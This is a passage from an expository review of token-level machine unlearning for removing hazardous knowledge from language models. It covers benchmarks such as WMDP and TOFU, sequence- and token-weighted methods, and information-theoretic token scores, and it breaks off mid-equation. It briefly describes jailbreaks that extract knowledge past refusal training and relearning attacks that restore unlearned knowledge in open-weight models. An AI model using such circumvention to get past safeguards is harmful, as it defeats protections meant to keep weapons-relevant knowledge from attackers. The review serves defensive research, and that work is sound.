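# Which tokens carry dangerous knowledge, and what token-level unlearning leaves behind

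## Language models, hazardous knowledge and unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. Interest in it grew out of privacy laws, which in some places let people demand that their data be deleted. Researchers have since applied it to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. Unlearning is difficult in a language model because the model has no list of facts from which an engineer could delete one. The parameters that let it complete a sentence about a person or a virus also produce its grammar.

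### How a language model comes to hold facts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while a rare name takes several. In the sentence "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Bergen", about an invented novelist, "grew", "up" and "in" would probably be one token each, and "Varnholt" might become "Var", "n" and "holt". *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) uses models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

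At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. An example in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) has a model continue a phrase about knowledge with "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and" and "understanding", which makes six separate predictions. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

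p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training works on the same quantity. The training program runs real text through the model and computes a loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. Learning ordinary English lowers the loss on a comma or an article. But nothing in English makes Bergen a likelier home for Ilse Varnholt than Porto, so the loss on "Bergen" falls only if the weights come to link her name with the town.

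In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a small model. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and tracked its loss on the attribute tokens alone. The model first learned how common each value was overall. Its loss then stayed flat, at the level of an ideal predictor with no information about any individual, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After that, it began to match particular people with particular values. The test sentences used wordings that had not appeared in training for that person, so a good score required more than repeating a memorised string. Zucchet and colleagues reserve the word "knowledge" for information that the model can use apart from the form in which it appeared in training. A method that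 only stops a model from reciting a sentence does not remove knowledge in that sense.

Such facts take up space in a model's weights. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that reasoning cannot produce the founding year of an obscure institution, so the weights have to store it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

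### Why developers want some knowledge removed

Here "hazardous knowledge" means information that would help someone mount a biological, chemical or computer attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) sorts a model's knowledge into three levels: general science, which the model should keep; expert knowledge that lies close to a weapon; and directly dangerous information. It proposes removing the middle level, on the reasoning that much of the directly dangerous information depends on it. Deciding where the middle level begins takes judgement. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, especially in computer security, and removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. The paper therefore suggests giving the public the reduced model and reserving the full one for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

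The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The model still has the knowledge, however, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) can extract it. Removing the knowledge would add a second safeguard, because a successful jailbreak would then give the attacker nothing useful. Developers have reason to want this. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

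The case for removing hazardous knowledge is stronger still when a developer publishes a model's weights. As O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance*, a company that keeps its weights private can filter what goes in and out, but once the weights are available for download, no one can recall the copies and anyone can train them further. They note that existing techniques for making open models resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of such training, often fewer. Li and colleagues also concede that their unlearning method did not prevent open models from relearning what it had removed. Developers therefore most need removal when they release weights openly, which is also when a relearning attack, a brief retraining of the unlearned model, is easiest to carry out.

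### Proxies for real hazards

A public list of questions and answers about building a weapon would help people build one. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous information, and removed whatever their experts flagged as sensitive. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), was first published with 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in computer security and 412 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

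Li and colleagues made one check of whether the proxy tracks the hazard. They had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for biology, although the private questions came from the same process and have the same format. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may be unable to combine the pieces into a working sequence of steps. WMDP has nevertheless stayed in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) relies on it.

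The other way around the problem is to study forgetting on harmless material and assume that the mechanism carries over. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They then trained existing models on the pairs, so that every fact to be forgotten had one known source. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) described TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

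### Forget set, retain set and reference model

An unlearning experiment starts with two collections of text. The model should lose the content of the forget set but perform as before on the retain set. In TOFU, both sets consist of question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. For WMDP, Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Utility is how well the model still performs on material it was not meant to forget. With WMDP, researchers usually measure it by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

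The standard for real forgetting is that an unlearned model behaves just like a reference model trained from the start without the forget set. Retraining a large model this way takes too much compute to be practical, which is why people use unlearning instead. TOFU avoids this problem because its facts enter in a short final round of training, and repeating that round without the forget set takes little compute. Maini and colleagues then compare the two models on a "truth ratio", the average probability of several wrong answers to a question divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer. They use a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model's ratios could have come from the same distribution as the reference model's. With 2 authors to forget, none of the four methods they tried reached a p-value of even 0.05, the usual threshold, so the unlearned models were still distinguishable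 from the reference. With more authors, the methods that came close to the reference ruined the model for other uses.

Matching the reference model is a different goal from making the right answer as unlikely as possible. A model never trained on text about Ilse Varnholt would still give Bergen some modest probability, as it would any town, so a probability of practically zero shows that someone has tampered with the model. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this over-unlearning and count it as a privacy leak because it shows that the text was once in the training data. WMDP has no reference model, so the chance score of 25% takes its place. This standard is rougher, since a model trained without the hazardous papers might still get some questions right from general biology.

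MUSE uses real text, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores each method on six criteria. Three concern the data's owner: the model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content or reveal that it was trained on it. The other three concern the company running the model: the model's utility after unlearning, the size of the forget set the method can handle, and how well it handles successive requests. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Most reduced both word-for-word reproduction and question-answering to some degree, often with a large loss of utility, and only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

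*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people, with 13,131 probes for what a model still holds about them and another 11,379 for neighbouring facts that it should keep. It names the person to be forgotten but supplies no forget set or retain set, because facts from ordinary pretraining come from many documents that nobody could track down. Instead, the original model writes texts about the person, and these serve as the forget set. RWKU is closer than TOFU to the problem of hazardous knowledge, which a model also absorbs from scattered sources long before anyone tries to remove it.

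### Three sequence-level methods

Most unlearning methods are a further round of training with a two-part objective, which Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write in its general form. The training program looks for weights θ that minimise

forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

where the forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss is low when it does well on the retain set, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

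Gradient ascent changes a model's weights to raise the usual next-token loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. Jang and colleagues, who introduced this method for sequences of tokens in language models, found that it made target passages hard to extract with little or no damage to the larger models they tried, as long as they removed only a few passages at a time. Removing larger batches did substantial harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The loss has no upper limit, and its gradient does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the text. On the TOFU benchmark, utility soon fell to zero and the model produced gibberish, an outcome they call catastrophic collapse.

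Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO forget loss is the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating shows that each update is a gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. As the answer becomes less likely, r shrinks towards zero and the push dies away with it. When β is close to zero the multiplier stays near 1, and the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. On TOFU it was the first method to give reasonable results when half of the data had to go, while earlier ones already struggled with a tenth.

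Representation misdirection (RMU) computes its losses on activations, the lists of numbers that the network produces for each token on the way to a prediction, rather than on output probabilities. At one chosen layer, the forget loss is the squared distance between the activations on forget-set tokens and a fixed random direction, scaled by a constant. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and the original activations on retain-set tokens. As a result, later layers receive noise when the model processes hazardous text. Li and colleagues first published a version named CUT, which computed the direction from pairs of prompts that cast the model as a novice or an expert. CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the computer security questions. Average accuracy on MMLU fell only from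 58.5% to 57.0%, but accuracy on its virology and computer security questions dropped steeply.

All three methods work on whole sequences. Gradient ascent weights every token's loss equally, NPO applies one multiplier to a whole answer, and RMU pushes the activations at every token towards the same target. If the sentence about Ilse Varnholt were in the forget set, "in" would count for as much as "Bergen". *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) argues that this is wasteful and harmful, because only some tokens carry the fact and updates on the rest add noise and reduce the model's utility. Token-targeted methods therefore act only on selected tokens, or act more strongly on them than on the rest.

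The argument is easy to accept for an invented biography, where a template puts the fact in a known place. A biology research paper has no such template, and its content may lie as much in how ordinary words connect as in the rare words. It is therefore an open question where in a text the hazardous knowledge is, and what remains in the model after a method suppresses the tokens it picked.

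## Surprisal, entropy and word frequency as measures of information

A method that acts only on selected tokens needs a score for each token. Most scores in use come from information theory, which grew out of telegraph and telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and asked how much information the choice produces. He set meaning aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Anyone who uses his measures to find knowledge in a text therefore has to show that they work for that purpose.

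### Surprisal and entropy

The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount that a choice between two equally likely possibilities produces. A teletype machine with 32 equally likely symbols produces 5 bits per symbol, because 32 is 2 multiplied by itself five times. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. For a token in a text, this quantity is the surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token | all the tokens before it)

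Surprisal is the same quantity as the loss that a training program computes at each position, but in a different unit. Training programs use natural logarithms, and one natural unit is about 1.44 bits. Gradient ascent on a forget set therefore raises the surprisal of the tokens in it. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens' surprisals add up to the surprisal of the text.

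Suppose a model that has never read about the invented novelist Ilse Varnholt processes the sentence "Ilse Varnholt's date of birth was June 14, 1951". If it gives "was" a probability of 0.9 after "birth", the surprisal of "was" is 0.15 bits. If it then gives "June" a probability of 0.08, the surprisal of "June" is 3.6 bits, about the same as for a blind guess among twelve months. If the model then trains on her biography until it can recite it, and the probability of "June" rises to 0.95, the surprisal of "June" falls to 0.07 bits. Surprisal depends on the context and on the model making the prediction, so it can change even when the word and the fact stay the same.

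Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that could come next, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon derived this formula from three requirements. H should change smoothly with the probabilities; it should grow with the number of possibilities when all are equally likely; and splitting one choice into two successive choices should not change the total. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.46 bits. One can also choose among them by tossing a fair coin, which takes 1 bit, and then, half the time, making a second choice with two-to-one odds, which takes 0.92 bits. The total is again 1 + 0.92/2 = 1.46 bits. Shannon proved that only this formula, up to a choice of unit, meets the requirements. He also wrote that the theory did not need this proof and that the definitions would be justified by their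 implications.

Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and for n possibilities it is highest, at log₂ n, when all are equally likely. It can differ widely from surprisal at the same position. Suppose the token that came next had a probability of 0.5, and therefore a surprisal of 1 bit. If one other token has the remaining probability, the entropy is also 1 bit. If 1,024 other tokens share it equally, each has a surprisal of 11 bits, and the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 bits. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* to argue that entropy is the better guide to which tokens matter in unlearning. They reason that few other tokens are plausible where "the" belongs, while many are plausible where a person's name belongs.

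Shannon also estimated that the structure of English determines about half of what people write in it, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. One test is to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If the reader succeeds with half of the letters missing, those letters carried no information in Shannon's sense. The distinction between structural and informative tokens applies the same idea to words. A reader who had never heard of Ilse Varnholt could restore "was" but not "June".

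### Frequency and rare words

Word frequency is a cruder measure that needs no language model. A word's relative frequency is the number of times it occurs in a collection of text divided by the total number of words. The negative logarithm of this frequency is the surprisal the word would have for a model that ignored context. The same calculation works for letters. In the figures Shannon used, E makes up 12% of English text and W makes up 2%, so E has a surprisal of 3.1 bits and W has 5.6 bits wherever they occur.

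Shannon showed by generating text that word frequency leaves out how words depend on the words before them. Words drawn at random according to their frequency gave "representing and speedily is an good apt or come can", which has the right mix of rare and common words but makes no sense. When each word also depended on the one before it, the output included the ten-word run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable.

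Frequency has nevertheless worked well in search engines, where Karen Spärck Jones introduced the standard way of using it in 1972. If a term occurs in n of a collection's N documents, a match on that term is weighted in proportion to log(N/n). In a library of 1,000 medical articles, a word that appears in 500 of them would weigh 1 bit, and a drug name that appears in two would weigh about 9 bits. She reasoned that a term found in half of the documents does little to distinguish them. The weighting considerably improved results on three test collections. She gave frequent terms less weight instead of dropping them because she found that searches needed them to perform well overall. Her measure reflects how well a word distinguishes documents, which is different from whether it carries a fact in a particular sentence. For example, "June" would get the same weight in a birth date as in a remark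 about the weather.

Linguists have compared frequency with surprisal by testing which better explains word length. An old law, due to George Zipf, holds that frequent words tend to be short. In 2011 Steven Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Edward Gibson computed each word's surprisal from the words just before it, averaged this over all the word's occurrences, and reported that in ten languages the average predicted word length much better than frequency did. The US National Science Foundation, which supported the work, explained that counting words in isolation ignores the regular dependencies between them. According to Petrini et al. (2026), in *The optimality of word lengths*, later research found that the effect is weaker than Zipf's law and absent in some of the languages tested. One of those later studies, *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, calls the picture "quite complex" and questions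 whether probabilities computed from short runs of written words match what a language user finds predictable. Taking context into account is reasonable in principle, but it does not reliably predict even word length better than frequency does.

### Surprisal and the effort of reading

The best evidence that surprisal measures something outside engineering comes from research on reading. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), Hale proposed that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. He used a grammar whose rules have probabilities, most of them estimated from 500 newspaper sentences. After each word, a program adds up the probabilities of all the analyses that fit the sentence so far. The word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the total before the word to the total after it.

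Hale tried this on a famously confusing sentence, "the horse raced past the barn fell". Readers take "raced" as the main verb and get lost at "fell", because the sentence means "the horse that was raced past the barn fell". In Hale's simulation, "fell" had a surprisal of 5.9 bits, and no earlier word had more than 1. A second simulation compared "the banker told about the buy-back resigned" with a version with "who was" before "told", which rules out the wrong reading early. The surprisal of "resigned" was 6.7 bits without the extra words and 5.9 with them. The simulations predicted difficulty that was already known, and Hale did not time any readers.

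Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, explained why surprisal should predict reading difficulty. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to every complete sentence, with its grammatical analysis, that could grow out of the words so far. The next word rules some of them out and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/p, where p is the probability the reader had given to that word. Levy measures the size of this change by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Since this ratio is 1/p for every remaining sentence, the average is log(1/p), which is the surprisal. For example, a word with a probability of one quarter makes every remaining sentence four times as likely, a change of 2 bits. The proof does not depend on the kind of grammar the reader uses, and Levy found that a range of published experiments largely agreed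 with the theory. He also noted that a rival proposal by Hale, which ties difficulty to the change in the reader's uncertainty about the whole sentence, can give quite different predictions.

Surprisal theory predicts that reading times fall linearly as the logarithm of a word's probability rises. Smith and Levy (2013) tested this by combining a language model with two large sets of reading times, and found a logarithmic relationship across six orders of magnitude of probability. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) disputed this, having found that processing times fell linearly with probability itself, both when people read at their own pace and when they named pictures. That would fit a simpler account, in which readers guess one word at a time, in proportion to its probability, and save a fixed amount of time whenever they guess right. The review *Prediction in reading* illustrates the difference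 with an example in which raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 shortens reading time as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1 on the logarithmic account, but only a tenth as much on the linear one.

Differences in how the studies estimated word probability may explain part of the conflict. *Is the relationship between word probability and processing difficulty linear or logarithmic?* (2021) points out that most studies in favour of surprisal took their probabilities from text corpora, whereas Brothers and Kuperberg used people's guesses. Newer evidence favours a logarithmic relationship. *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear* repeated the disputed experiment with eye tracking and found a logarithmic effect. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, which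 analysed six reading datasets with several language models.

For unlearning, whether reading effort follows surprisal or raw probability matters most among improbable words. Words with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by 6.6 bits of surprisal, but if effort were linear in probability, readers would hardly notice the difference. The evidence on the whole supports treating such differences as real. However, it concerns the effort of reading a word, which is a poor measure of what a reader learns about the world.

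### Surprising tokens without knowledge, and knowledge without surprising tokens

A typing error is the simplest example of the gap. If "birth" appears as "brith", the token or tokens at that point have very high surprisal for nearly any model, but a reader learns nothing about the novelist from them. Levy's proof helps to explain why, because his reader chooses among sentences that are specified down to their exact words. The misprint therefore causes a large update about which letters are on the page and none about Ilse Varnholt.

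Real text contains many surprising tokens of this kind. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a language model with about a billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on some 320,000 held-out tokens. About 11% of these tokens had a high loss at both the start and the end. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to randomness that training could not remove, and many of the tokens they examined with persistent or fluctuating losses were noise.

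Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHRED* that the first tokens of a document tend to be improbable only because the model has so little context. They exclude these tokens from unlearning because suppressing them would damage the model's general ability to write without removing anything it had memorized.

Surprisal can also be high because there are many ways of saying the same thing. In *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, people guessed each of the 2,689 words in 55 passages. Only 5% of the content words were highly predictable, and for most words people favoured some other word over the one printed. Yet they could often easily predict the next word's grammatical form and general meaning when they could not predict the word itself. A model may likewise divide its probability among "doctor", "physician" and "GP", which raises both surprisal and entropy even though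 the content is hardly in doubt.

The opposite case, in which unsurprising words carry important information, is a more serious problem for removing knowledge by removing surprising words. Every word in the medicine label "take one tablet before breakfast and two after dinner" is common. If a model finds "before" and "after" equally likely in the first half, "before" has a surprisal of 1 bit, less than a third of what "June" had in the birth date, although a patient who mistakes it for "after" may take the drug wrongly. Word frequency is an even worse measure here, because swapping "one" with "two" and "before" with "after" changes the instruction but not the frequency of any word in it. Surprisal does depend on word order, but the information in a procedure is spread across many tokens with modest surprisal, so none stands out. Experiments are needed to determine whether hazardous texts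 are more like the birth date or the medicine label.

### When the model has memorized the fact

Unlearning adds a difficulty that research on readers does not have, because the model has already learned the text to be forgotten. A program that uses the model's own predictions to pick the most surprising tokens becomes less likely to find a fact as the model memorizes it better. In the birth-date example, "June" began with far more surprisal than "was" (3.6 bits against 0.15) and ended with less (0.07 bits), so the program would now choose "was" ahead of "June".

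Entropy has the same problem, though less severely. If the other eleven months share the remaining 0.05 probability evenly, the entropy at "June" after memorization is 0.46 bits. If one alternative such as "is" has the remaining 0.1 at "was", the entropy there is 0.47 bits. The entropies at the two positions differed by about 3 bits before memorization and are nearly equal after it.

Hu and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice, because a selection rule needs only the ranking of tokens by probability within a text. They reason that training raises the probability of every token, but wordings that the rest of the training data also supports end up more probable than names and dates that occur in one document. On this view, "June" might rise to 0.95 while "was" rises to 0.99. They hold that the ranking survives even when a model has memorized a document so thoroughly that every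 token in it is probable.

A test by Koh and colleagues suggests that the order survives only in part. They used the TOFU question-answer pairs, with labels marking the words that contain the core of each answer, and measured how well several scores separate these words from the rest. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen informative token scores higher than a randomly chosen structural one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scoring tokens by one minus their probability, which ranks them in the same order as surprisal, gave 0.66. The structural token is therefore more surprising in about a third of such comparisons. They also found that the model predicted some informative tokens with high confidence, as one would expect after memorization. Scoring tokens by entropy instead raised the result by at least 0.06.

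The labels limit what this test can establish. They mark a short answer as the knowledge and everything else as structure, which suits an invented biography. But a score could match them perfectly and still miss an important word such as "before" in the directions for a medicine.

### Comparing two models

One way around memorization is to compare two models that differ in whether they have learned the material. Instead of asking how surprising a token is, one asks how much less surprising it is to the model that has learned the text:

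difference = log₂ (probability with the text / probability without it)

The table applies this to the examples above, with made-up probabilities.

| Token | Surprisal without the text | Surprisal with the text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was" in the birth date | 0.15 bits (p = 0.9) | 0.15 bits (p = 0.9) | 0 |
| "June" in the birth date | 3.6 bits (p = 0.08) | 0.07 bits (p = 0.95) | 3.6 bits |
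| "before" on the medicine label | 1 bit (p = 0.5) | 0.07 bits (p = 0.95) | 0.9 bits |
| A typing error that the model did not memorize | 13.3 bits (p = 0.0001) | 13.3 bits (p = 0.0001) | 0 |
| A typing error that it did memorize | 13.3 bits (p = 0.0001) | 0.07 bits (p = 0.95) | 13.2 bits |

"June" again scores far higher than "was", and an ordinary typing error no longer scores high because its surprisal is the same under both models. But an error that one model learned along with the rest of the page scores highest of all, because the comparison picks out whatever a model learned from a particular text, including its mistakes. "Before" still scores much lower than "June".

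Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison well known in 2024, for the opposite purpose of teaching a model more efficiently. In their tracking experiment, 51% of tokens had a low loss throughout, leaving little to learn from them. Another 12% became harder to predict during training, and the loss fell clearly on only 26%. To find the tokens worth training on, they trained a second model on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. (They call it a reference model, in a different sense from the retrained model that serves as the standard for forgetting.) A token's "excess loss" is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of this second model. It is high where the second model predicts well and the model in training does not yet, and low where both do well or both do badly.

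Lin and colleagues then trained a model of about a billion parameters on only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss. Its average score on mathematics and science tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on every token. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 70% of the tokens, the scores were 66.2% and 55.8%. These results are strong evidence that comparing two models can identify useful tokens. Some of the gain presumably came from the high-quality text that guided the selection. When they did without such text, the average improvement was at most 3.3%.

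In later work on training models, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, objected that the second model is expensive to make and that, as earlier work had shown, its quality strongly affects which tokens the method selects. They instead compared the model being trained with an earlier version of itself. They also argued that no measure based on loss can fully capture meaning, since a common word with little meaning may have about the same excess loss as a word the task depends on, and a token that stays hard to predict may be essential for predicting the tokens after it. They therefore added a second score, based on how strongly each token of a response draws on the instruction. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the combination beat training on all tokens by up to 4.3% and earlier selection methods by up to 2.8%. Combining the two scores consistently worked better than using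 either alone, which supports their argument that loss alone is not enough.

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) applies the idea to unlearning. In one version of the method, one assistant model trains on all the data and another only on the retain set, and tokens on which their predictions differ enough become targets. Such a pair is easy to build for TOFU's invented facts, but not for knowledge from ordinary pretraining. If a fact about a pathogen appears in the forget set and also in a textbook that remains in the second model's training data, both models will predict it well. Their predictions will then barely differ, so the method will treat the fact as ordinary language and not target it.

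## How methods choose tokens and suppress them

Token-targeted methods keep most of the machinery of gradient ascent, NPO or RMU and add a weight for each token. If wᵢ is the weight of token i in a forget-set text and ℓᵢ is the loss at that position, the forget loss becomes

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ

In the simplest case ℓᵢ is log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the token, so lowering the loss makes the token less likely. With every weight at 1, this is ordinary gradient ascent. If "Bergen", Ilse Varnholt's home town, has a weight of 1 and every other token has 0, the forget loss acts only on that word. The model's predictions for the other words can still change because they depend on the same parameters. Some methods therefore also train the model to keep its original predictions at the unselected positions.

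Methods also differ in what they train the model to predict instead. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever "Bergen" loses must go to other tokens, and log pᵢ does not specify which. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may all go to one close synonym, which would leave the model about as certain as before.

### Weights from confidence, entropy and grammar

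Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Qizhou Wang and colleagues published in 2025, sets a token's weight to p^α, where p is the token's probability under the current model and α is a positive constant such as 5. The weight falls as training lowers that probability. With α = 5, it is 0.77 when the probability is 0.95 and 0.00001 when the probability is 0.1. The weight therefore nearly stops the suppression of a token once its probability is low, much as NPO's multiplier does for a whole answer. WGA gives the most weight to the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, whether or not they carry facts, and many of them are commas and articles.

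SatImp, which Puning Yang and colleagues published the same year, multiplies this weight by a factor that shrinks as confidence rises, to favour informative tokens. Koh and colleagues describe its formula inconsistently. Their table gives p^α(1 − p^α), which peaks at a probability of 0.87 for α = 5, but their text puts the peak at 0.83, which matches p^α(1 − p). The second formula is probably the original, because Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tune a separate exponent for each of the two factors in *Learning What to Forget*. With either formula, the weight is highest for tokens that the model predicts confidently but not with near certainty.

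Koh and colleagues' own method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), divides each token's entropy by the average entropy in the answer. The weights therefore average 1, so the method redistributes weight among tokens without changing the total. In a ten-token answer where one token has an entropy of 3 bits and the other nine have a third of a bit each, the high-entropy token gets a weight of 5 and the others get 0.56 each. A temperature setting controls how uneven the weights are. A high temperature flattens all the predictions and makes their entropies more alike, which brings the method closer to plain gradient ascent. Koh and colleagues tuned this setting separately for each size of forget set.

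A method called FUNDIAL chooses tokens by grammar, without using probabilities. It uses a parser to find the nouns in an answer and acts only on those. A variant acts only on named entities, such as people and places. When an answer repeats an author's name from the question, the method selects the name along with the fact, because the parser does not use the question.

The table compares these rules with Wan and colleagues' Selective Unlearning, which compares two assistant models, and with four methods explained on the following pages.

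| Method | Which tokens it acts on | What it needs for this | What it does at those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | All, with weight p^α | Nothing extra | Lowers the token's probability, with less and less force |
| SatImp | All, with the highest weight at fairly confident predictions | Nothing extra | Lowers the token's probability, with less and less force |
| ETW | All, in proportion to entropy | Nothing extra | Lowers the token's probability |
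| FUNDIAL | Nouns or named entities | A grammar parser | Trains the model towards its own predictions with the token's score reduced |
| Selective Unlearning | Those on which two assistant models differ enough | Two trained assistant models | Lowers the token's probability |
| TokenUnlearn | The 20% with the highest combined score for masking and entropy | A grammar parser | Applies gradient ascent, WGA, NPO or RMU |
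| SHRED | The least probable half | Nothing extra | Trains the model towards its original predictions without the memorized token |
| ATWU | All, with a weight learned during unlearning | A retain set | Lowers the token's probability, with less and less force |
| PALU | The first three of each sensitive passage | A language model that marks the passages | Evens out the 5,000 highest scores |

### SHRED: removing the least probable tokens

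SHRED, by Hu and colleagues, selects tokens by probability alone. It relies on their argument that names and dates stay less probable than the surrounding words even after memorization, so only a token's rank within its text matters.

The program runs the original model over each forget-set text and records its prediction at every position, leaving out the question or the opening words. It then sorts the remaining tokens by probability, selects the lowest half, and builds a target for every position. Unselected positions keep the original prediction as their target. At selected positions, the program removes the memorized token from the prediction and scales up the rest to add to 1. If "June" had a probability of 0.95 and the other eleven months shared the remaining 0.05 equally, each of the eleven would now have a probability of 1/11. The program then trains a copy of the model to match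 these targets, measuring distance by relative entropy. To remove other wordings of the answer too, a variant also removes the most probable alternatives, up to 90% of the total probability.

The unselected half of each text serves as the retain set, so SHRED needs no separate one. This helps when the knowledge came from scattered sources and nobody can say exactly what belongs in a retain set. The targets are also fixed, so training has a natural end point. On TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 of its level for tens of thousands of steps after the method converged.

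The same design makes selection errors serious, because it trains the model to preserve any informative token left in the unselected half. One of Hu and colleagues' examples may show this. The forget set gives an invented author's date of birth as June 9, 1951. After SHRED, the model answered March 25, 1951, which they count as forgotten even though the year is correct. A model retrained without the forget set answered August 12, 1971. This single example cannot show why the model still gave the correct year after SHRED.

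### TokenUnlearn: masking the question

Wu and Zhou look for tokens whose probability depends on what the question is about. They use a parser to find the nouns in each forget-set question and mask them. The model then processes the answer twice, once after the original question and once after the masked one. A token's masking score is the absolute difference between its two log-probabilities. If the probability of "Bergen" falls from 0.95 to 0.02 when the nouns are masked, its score is 5.6 bits. If the probability of "in" falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, its score is 0.01 bits.

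The program also computes each token's entropy, to catch facts that the model learned only weakly. It rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 within the answer and adds them, giving the masking score 70% of the weight. In the "hard" version of the method, training acts only on the 20% of tokens with the highest totals, while in the "soft" version it acts on all tokens and gives more weight to those with higher totals.

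Masking has a weakness similar to the grammar rules' weakness. Answers in TOFU often repeat the name in the question, as in "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Bergen". A model can copy the name from the original question but not from the masked one, so the name probably gets a high masking score although it is not the fact to forget. "Bergen" may even get a lower score, since the answer has already supplied the name by that point. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that the scores depend on the masking strategy and may be less precise where a text expresses facts without explicit nouns.

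They also give a mathematical argument for selecting tokens at all. Each token contributes a gradient, which is the direction in which it would move the model's parameters. Wu and Zhou assume that certain directions remove the targeted knowledge, and that movement at right angles to them mostly harms other abilities. They call movement along the removal directions signal and the rest noise. They further assume that the gradients of knowledge-carrying tokens point, on average, along the removal directions, and that the gradients of all other tokens point, on average, at right angles to them. The expected noise in an update is then at most

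(1 + ρ(T − 1)) × Σ wᵢ² nᵢ

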